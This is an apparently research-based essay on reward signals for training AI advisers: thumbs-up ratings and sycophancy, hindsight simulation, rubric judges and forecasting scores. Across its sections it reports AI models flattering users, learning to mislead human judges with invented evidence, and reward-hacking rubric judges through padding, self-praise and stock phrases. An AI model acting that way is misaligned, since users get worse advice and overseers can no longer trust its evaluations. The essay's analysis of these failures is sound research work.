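The user's opinion of the advice is the easiest substitute for an outcome to collect. The woman with the job offer can press a thumbs-up button as soon as she finishes reading, years before anyone knows whether she chose well. Her rating is a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the outcome the developer wants, and such ratings are plentiful. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer a week, OpenAI would collect about 71,000 ratings a day, compared with 56 real outcomes a day in the earlier example with 10,000 advisees.

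In the notation of the previous section, her rating is

*q* = *v*(*m*, *b*, *x*).

The value of *q* depends on the message, on what she believes after reading it, and on who she is. It doesn't depend on the outcome *y*, which hasn't happened yet. A model can raise *q* by giving better advice, but also by praising the choice she already favored, telling her that the new company is safer than it is, or arguing so fluently that she stops looking for objections. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the habit of agreeing with users without good reason.

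### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, the company's account doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone did.

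The decision to release the update is at least as informative as the training. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update. This fits premise 4, that developers put their effort where they can measure progress, because the favorable figures outweighed a correct impression that nobody had measured. OpenAI later said it would let such impressions block a release even when the figures look good.

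### Answers that convince without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had already found a similar effect in an experiment where they knew the right answers. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

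After RLHF, people approved of the passage answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and of the programs 14.3 points more often, but correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. For the passage questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of that task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the judges' overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. For programs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

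The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. They invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests that the judges wrote.

For the programs, Wen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests, instead of using a reward model. They chose this rule because the judges tended to check little more than that. So a model can also learn to mislead people when a program computes the reward, if that program checks too little. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. The simple remedy for code is to run more tests, but nobody has a longer list of tests for whether the woman should move.

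These models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and their judges had little time. More careful judges might have caught more of the errors, but a developer who collects millions of quick ratings is also relying on hurried judges.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy has persisted since the GPT-4o episode, at least in some kinds of advice. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to find those in which people sought personal guidance. A second classifier rated Claude's sycophancy by whether it pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's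 blog (2026).

Anthropic then trained newer models on data about relationship guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in such conversations half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. Developers can apparently reduce sycophancy if they measure it, which supports the weak form of the argument. But Anthropic was grading its own models, and its classifier mostly measures the manner of a response. Assessing how much praise an idea deserves would require assessing how good the idea is. Anthropic says the question of how to measure good guidance remains open.

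Sycophancy rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some researchers count agreement with false claims, while others count support for a user's side in a quarrel or a failure to question how the user describes a situation.

Supporting someone in a conflict can do harm even when every statement in the advice is true. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who received other advice, by 28% when they read a hypothetical chat and by 10% when they talked with the AI themselves. Users also preferred the sycophantic advice at the time, so a company that trains on their ratings has a reason to keep the sycophancy. Bad advice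 is harder to notice when it is fluent, but people do notice some of it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

### Rating advice after seeing what follows

If people rate advice too early, the obvious remedy is to let them rate it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is a shop in which a chatbot can see the features and prices of three products but the customer can't see the features. Training works as follows:

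1. A simulated customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about the products.
2. The simulated customer buys one of the three or nothing.
3. A "world model", a language model that predicts consequences, supplies the result, such as a television that turns out to have only 4K.
4. The rater, who now knows the result, compares two such episodes and picks the better service.
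5. The chatbot trains on these choices, just as in ordinary RLHF.

In this experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played both the world model and the customer who rates the service. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for this setting, and another 10,000 each for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

The method bases the reward on the world model's predictions instead of the customer's expectations. An immediate rating reflects E[*u*(*y*, *x*) | *b*], the value the customer expects given what she now believes, and the chatbot can raise it by misleading her. A hindsight rating reflects E[*u*(*y*, *x*) | *a*], the value the world model predicts given what she did. The chatbot's message can still influence her action, but it can't improve the television's screen. The separation is imperfect because the rater also sees the conversation and may reward charm.

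Liang and colleagues measured "true utility" separately. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Any other customer's score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the cheapest 8K television costs 800 euros and a customer who needs one pays 1,000 for a different 8K model, the score is 0.8.

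In simulation, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and returns counted as regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
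|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Customers of the first chatbot were worse off than if they had bought nothing, yet they were about as satisfied at first as customers of the second. If the differences in the table are the true ones, Lehr's formula implies that a developer would need about 6,400 people per group to detect the difference in immediate ratings, and that difference favors the worse chatbot. With hindsight ratings, the developer would need about 26 per group, the same number as with true utility.

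This is the best evidence so far against the strong form of premise 3. The task was advice, the reward took little time or money to produce, and real people ended up better off. But the advice was easy to check, because the requirement was a single feature and a table listed which products had it. For the job offer, the world model would have to predict whether the company will survive and whether the woman will make friends in the new city. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model don't reward the chatbot for deception, since its messages can't affect them. That seems right about honesty, but the mistakes can still train the chatbot to give bad advice. If the world model always predicts that people who move will be happy within a year, training will favor advice to move.

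In the method's human test, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a suitable television would never find out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

### Practice with simulated users

A simulated person can also take part in the conversation itself, so that a model that asks a question during training gets an answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a goal that the assistant couldn't see. They rewarded each reply by the conversations that it led to:

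reward for reply *m* = E[*R*(whole conversation) | conversation so far, *m*].

To estimate this average, they continued the simulated conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The score *R* combined success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and an AI judge's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user. In one example, the user asked for code to split a text file into words. A judge that saw only single replies preferred an assistant that immediately wrote code based on wrong guesses over one that first asked what the user wanted. Looking two turns ahead reversed the ranking.

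The training raised the share of coding problems solved from 11.0% to 13.0%, and of hard mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5%, compared with the original model instructed to ask questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, compared with the original model. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

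Training with a simulated user may work better when the simulator resembles real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with the same algorithm and AI judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was trained on what people typed in a large public collection of chats. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the simulator based on real chats won 58% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, while the one trained with the role-playing model won 51%, no better than chance.

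Role-players are too cooperative. They write tidy, predictable messages, while real people leave things out and rephrase confusingly. A more capable role-player didn't help significantly, but a larger simulator trained on real chats did. The assistant trained with the role-player had also learned habits that suited that partner. It gained 20 points on the judges' 100-point scale when it talked with the role-player, but only 12 with the other simulator. The two teams used different assistants and rewards, so this doesn't directly overturn Wu and colleagues' result, but it does mean that success with a simulated user is poor evidence of success with people.

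The simulator based on real chats produced its largest gains in creative writing, role playing and editing, and no significant gain in mathematics or coding. That is encouraging for judgment support, since these skills lag when models are trained on checkable rewards. But in both human studies, people wrote documents and judged the help immediately. Chat logs don't record what people did the following month, so a simulator trained on them can imitate the woman's questions but can't show how her move turned out. A simulator that imitates people well may also respond to flattery as readily as they do.

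### Influence is easier to measure than benefit

A developer can check whether a model changed someone's mind by asking their opinion before and after the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

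The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for everyone except the random members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight hours of paid time researching them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points, compared with control) | AI's lead over them (points) |
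|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They matched it only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 under these limits, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

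AI also affected how much people donated in a separate experiment, where they could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues prompted these models to persuade and didn't train them for it, but their measurement would make a convenient reward. Participants earned £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80, and the score is available when it ends. Scoring persuasion doesn't require knowing whether the policy discussed is any good, whereas to reward benefit, a developer would have to know which way people's opinions ought to move. The researchers withheld most of their transcripts, partly because others could use transcripts labeled with their persuasive effect to train models. Wei Dai has a similar fear,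 that AI will get better at convincing people faster than it gets better at being right.

Lasting influence is harder to measure. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A developer who wanted to change minds permanently would face some of the same delay and noise as one who wanted to give good advice, but a seller may only need a customer to make one decision before the effect wears off.

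Developers can narrow the gap on questions with known answers by rewarding a model when its reader ends up believing the right one. A model that argued someone into a mistake would get no reward. Wen and colleagues already had the correct answers and people's verdicts after reading the arguments, which is all the data this requires. But at three minutes per verdict, people would need 400 hours to judge 8,000 attempts. A simulated reader would be much faster, but it would have to fall for the same bad arguments as people do. Otherwise, the model could learn to fool people with arguments that the simulator rejects or never encounters.

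## Rubrics and AI judges as a reward for open-ended work

A rubric reward comes from an AI judge, a language model that marks each answer against a written list of criteria such as "states the maximum safe dose". This reward needs neither an answer key nor the user's approval. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI researchers adopted them, first to test language models and then to train them.

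### From criteria to a reward

Experts can write the criteria by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. That is expensive, so in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. The model also labeled each criterion, and the researchers gave each label a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid.

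The judge reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and decides whether the answer meets each one. If *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ.

The same formula covers a unit test, which is a rubric with one criterion. GRPO can use the rubric score exactly as it uses test results. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole list of criteria and give a single score from 1 to 10. This method worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because good weights are hard to choose.

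Suppose the woman with the job offer asks whether to take it, and an expert who has seen only her message writes three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the new salary with living costs in the new city | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests looking into the company's finances | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the effect on friends and family | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
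| Reward | | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 |

Answer A covers all three points in general terms. Answer B skips the company's finances but asks whether she has any reason to stay in her current city over the next few months. Her mother is having an operation in May, which she hadn't thought to mention, and the company would let her start in June if she asked. Answer B helps her more, but a GRPO update on these two answers would give A an advantage of +1 and B −1.

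### Gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. They compared rubric rewards with a simpler method, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which favors a model trained with them. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which is more independent of the training method.

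In a further experiment, they trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and varied what the judge received.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

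A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those an AI wrote from reference answers. If that holds elsewhere, developers can save a lot of expert time, as long as they have good reference answers.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to research plans, which are closer to judgment support because a scientist can revise a plan before acting on it. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each. The judge was a frozen copy of the model being trained, but it could provide a useful reward because it had the criteria, while the model writing the plans had only the goal.

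In 225 hours of evaluation, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria. On goals from medical papers and from recent preprints in other fields, AI judges using rubrics found relative improvements of 12% to 22%. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' preference reflects what they expected to work. But experts who study two plans closely are much harder to win over with a plan that only sounds good than users who click a thumbs-up button, and this evaluation is the best human evidence that rubric training improves work of this kind.

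Goel and colleagues also found early in the project that training made the plans much longer, since a longer plan is likely to meet more criteria and AI judges tend to prefer length. They had to penalize plans that exceeded a length limit.

### Gains that better judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, again including Gunjal, 2026) tested how much of the improvement is real. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. At regular intervals, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers against the same criteria. The researchers then calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit was rejected by all three panel members.

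| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was therefore undeserved. In about a third of the errors, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as when the criterion required three symptoms and the answer listed two. In the rest, it credited something the answer left out or only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the right one. The strong judge made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

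Training with the weak judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. When trained with the strong judge instead, the model reached 0.316.

The medical model trained with the strong judge produced a more worrying result. When the panel used the rubric to compare its answers with the untrained model's, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had nearly tripled in length, and on a seven-point scale they gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

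Mahmoud and colleagues offer the rubrics' weighting as a possible explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The model could therefore earn more by adding claims, some of which were false. Their evidence is a correlation, and they didn't test the explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

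The panel's preference for the untrained model may also partly reflect the judging instructions. When judging without a rubric, the panel was instructed to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favors the untrained model. No people compared the answers, and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

### A testbed with known flaws

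Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time:

training reward = judge's score + 0.5 × *b*,

where *b* is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was certain words, a phrase of good wishes, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. They tried each with medical questions and with a set of instruction-following tasks, training a 4-billion-parameter model.

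The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to find a feature sooner when good answers early in training already contained it. The first it found was good wishes on medical questions, while self-praise took more than 450 steps on both kinds of task.

Training without an added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The bias toward certain words left it at 44.4 and the bias toward good wishes at 43.2, so each removed most of the gain. A fixed bonus of 0.5 is probably a cruder flaw than most real judges have, and the score without the bonus came from an AI judge with biases of its own. The experiment is better evidence of what a judge's bias can do to a model than of how often this happens in practice.

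An AI agent that read the training logs identified when the hacking began to within 20 steps on average, even though it couldn't see which part of the reward came from the bias.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A model rewarded on the same criteria at every step can learn a template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-line code change that ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no template is rewarded every time. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair.

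They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the results on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. The table gives Sonnet's scores.

| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
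| About half the criteria ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Its best score is close to the ordinary model's, so a developer who stopped training the ordinary model at the right moment would get most of the benefit. That moment is hard to find because the weak judge's scores keep rising. Ignoring 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than using them all. Almost every result comes from a single training run, and all the models belong to one family.

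### What a better judge cannot repair

In the job example, the judge made no mistakes. Answer A really did meet all three criteria and answer B really did miss one, so replacing the judge with a perfect one would leave the rewards at 1.00 and 0.65. More generally, suppose that the value of an answer to her is

Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ + *v* × *o*,

where *o* is a quality that the rubric omits and *v* is how much it matters to her. A better judge measures each *c*ⱼ more accurately, but *o* still has no effect on the reward. If *o* cost nothing, training might leave it alone. But answers have limited room, and every added claim may be wrong, so training will sacrifice *o* whenever that helps to meet another criterion. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' results. The strong judge cut the loss of overall quality in medicine from 2.26 points to 0.95 by their measure, but the trained model was still worse than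 the untrained one.

Rubric Dropout can't supply a missing criterion either. The expert could add one, such as "asks about relevant circumstances", with a weight of 1.0. Answer A would then score 2.0 / 3.0, or 0.67, and B would score 2.3 / 3.0, or 0.77, so B would correctly rank higher. But the new criterion would also reward a model for ending every answer with a stock question, even to someone who has already explained everything. The expert can't write a more specific criterion, such as "asks about her mother's operation", because he doesn't know about the operation.

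Gunjal and colleagues recommend writing each criterion so that a judge can mark it without outside context. This makes grading more consistent, but it rules out criteria that depend on unrecorded facts about a person. Medical rubrics include some criteria about the patient's context, and models can do badly on them. Yang and colleagues' larger model, trained on the full rubric, met only 31% of these criteria, compared with 50% of clinical criteria overall. Ignoring half the rubric in training raised the figure to 44%, but made almost no difference in a smaller model.

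Developers could write private facts for a simulated client, as Wu and colleagues did with hidden goals in CollabLLM, and reward the adviser for discovering the ones that matter. The rubric could then mention the operation. Doctors can list many facts that patients commonly leave out, such as other medicines they take, but it is much harder to list what people leave out when they ask whether to move to another city.

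### The case for expert rubrics

Much professional work depends less on such details, or the details are already in the file. A hospital discharge summary should list the patient's medicines, explain any changes and say when to come back. A senior doctor could write those criteria in a few minutes, and a judge with the patient's record could check them. Goel and colleagues argue that the scores can be imperfect as long as they steer training toward better work, and their experts' preferences suggest that they did.

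AI judges also seem good enough at applying a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel and their strong judge with medical and science experts, and found about as much agreement as other studies have found between human graders. Their results suggest that rubrics written by physicians are better than the automated ones used in training. On HealthBench questions, AI judges using the physicians' rubrics agreed with judges using no rubric 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the automated medical rubrics. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of rubrics were for different questions and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on the physicians' rubrics.

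A professional who knows the criteria may not need to train a model. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained model the criteria for each medical question, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. With the criteria hidden, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria once it was given them.

I find this case persuasive where an expert can say in advance most of what separates good work from bad. This is partly true of critiques of the free-bus memo. A transport economist could write a rubric that rewards a critique for checking the ridership estimate, the lost fare revenue and the evidence from other cities, and a model trained on it would probably become a useful reviewer. But the most valuable criticism may be one the economist hasn't thought of, and the rubric wouldn't reward it.

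## Forecasting: a form of judgment that gained a reward signal

Forecasts can be scored without a rubric. If a transport economist gives free buses a 70% chance of raising ridership by a tenth within a year, the city's passenger counts will show whether it happened, and her forecast can be scored with a formula. Forecasting still long seemed a poor subject for reinforcement learning, because outcomes can take a year to arrive and depend a good deal on luck. Researchers avoided the wait by training on past events, and they account for luck by choosing the right scoring formula.

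### Why honesty scores best

The most common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so developers use the negative of the score as the reward. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

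The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when she states *p* = *q*. If the true chance is 70%, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating 1.0 gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. If the loss were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, and the true probability were 0.7, stating 0.7 would give an average loss of 0.42 and stating 1.0 only 0.30, so training would teach a model to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 99.9% and is wrong loses 6.9 points under the logarithmic score, three times as much as one who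 says 90%, while under the Brier score they lose 1.00 and 0.81.

The remaining 0.21 is luck, which no forecaster can remove, but luck is less of a problem here than with advice. In the notation of the earlier section on advice, the reward for a forecast is *r* = *S*(*m*, *y*), where *S* is the scoring rule. The reward doesn't require anyone to believe the forecast or act on it, and most events turn out the same way whatever a model predicts. We can therefore use one event to grade any number of attempts, all with the same luck, while the woman with the job offer will decide only once.

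### Past events with the answers hidden

A developer can grade a model's forecast of last year's election without waiting. The model sees only information from before a chosen date and states a probability, and a program checks it against what happened. Scoring the forecast in training takes a fraction of a second, even if the question originally took 180 days to resolve.

When a model forecasts events that have already happened, the answer can leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. The evidence given to the model may include later information, for example because a news article carries the wrong date. Or the outcome may have been in the model's pretraining data, in which case the model is recalling the outcome instead of forecasting it. Both kinds make a model look better than it will be on events that are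 still open.

Some leaks are harder to spot. Suppose a developer collects questions such as "Will the minister resign before the end of next year?" and keeps those that already have an answer. Before the deadline, only the questions where the minister has resigned have an answer, so a model could learn to say yes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this in its test by keeping only questions that were due to close before the dataset was built. It also used only test questions dated after the last training question had resolved, and had OpenAI's o3 look for headlines containing information that nobody could have had at the time.

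Hiding answers from the model also limits the supply of questions. Developers use events from after a model's initial training so that it can't recall the outcomes. Each new model's training data covers later events, so developers need new questions for each generation.

### Four training studies

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and then on 100,000 more generated by software. They gave the model headlines from before a randomly chosen date and used the negative Brier score as the reward. They used each question only once, because repeated passes led the model to memorize outcomes.

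*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and far fewer questions. Software wrote the 5,120 training questions from news published up to a certain date, and another language model looked up the outcomes in later news. The reward was the logarithmic score. Most of the researchers on these two studies work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates such training data.

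In both studies, someone else had gathered the evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to find its own evidence. The model could query an archive of dated news, read articles and run calculations before stating probabilities. It forecast the same event on several dates, each time with only the news available by then, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks.

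| Brier score (lower is better) | Before training | After training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | o1: 0.202; Polymarket: 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Ye and colleagues, Forecast-Dojo questions | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

The last row is on a different scale because many of its questions have several possible answers, and the score adds up the errors on all of them. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. The first row slightly overstates the benefit of training because the trained model combined seven answers to each question.

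These are real gains from modest amounts of data, and in the first two studies the trained model beat a model that was probably several times its size. But they started from a low base. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Its probabilities also differed from how often events happened by about 22 percentage points on average, which training cut to about 10. Some of the improvement therefore came from reducing overconfidence. Polymarket's prices, which pool the judgment of many bettors, were still much more accurate than the trained model in the first study, and the crowd's forecasts were also more accurate in the third.

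Ye and colleagues tested what their model had learned by changing which articles models used to make forecasts. Other models' scores improved by only 0.011 to 0.016 when they used articles found by the trained model rather than by the original model. When the trained and original models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. Most of the gain thus came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and a smaller part from finding better evidence.

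*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) removed the risk of leaks by asking about events that had not happened yet. Every evening the system took 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. Three small models searched the web and made forecasts, and 24 hours later the system looked up the results and used them to update the models. It discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not find an answer in time. With four attempts per question, this left each model roughly 1,300 scored attempts a day, compared with the 8.64 million that the earlier example's checkers could grade. All three models still improved in accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events) after eight days. However, the models could look up prediction-market prices, so part of what they learned may have been where to find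 other people's forecasts.

### When GRPO spoils a proper score

Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and GRPO samples eight forecasts, four of 0.7 and four of 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecasts score better by 0.08. If it doesn't, they score worse by 0.32. On average, the honest forecasts of 0.7 score better by 0.04.

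As in the insurance example, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in size. The bolder forecasts win seven times in ten, so they gain overall. Under a formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, this update would push the model as if the true chance were about 90%.

This problem appeared in the first Turtel study. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, but some answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and the researchers had to add penalties for this. Ye and colleagues found that the division made their model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top answer was right. A developer who tracked only right and wrong answers, as one would for mathematics, could easily miss that the probabilities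 had worsened.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Half its questions are about data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

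Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41, so the data gave almost no reason to reject equal accuracy. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which tend to need more judgment about one-off events.

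The institute warns that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. A new round with superforecasters, planned for autumn 2026, should give a fairer comparison, but no results seem to have appeared by the start of December.

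Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that constantly improving models are being compared with people's performance from two years ago. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the company also found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the market prices it had been given. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a high score may largely reflect the market.

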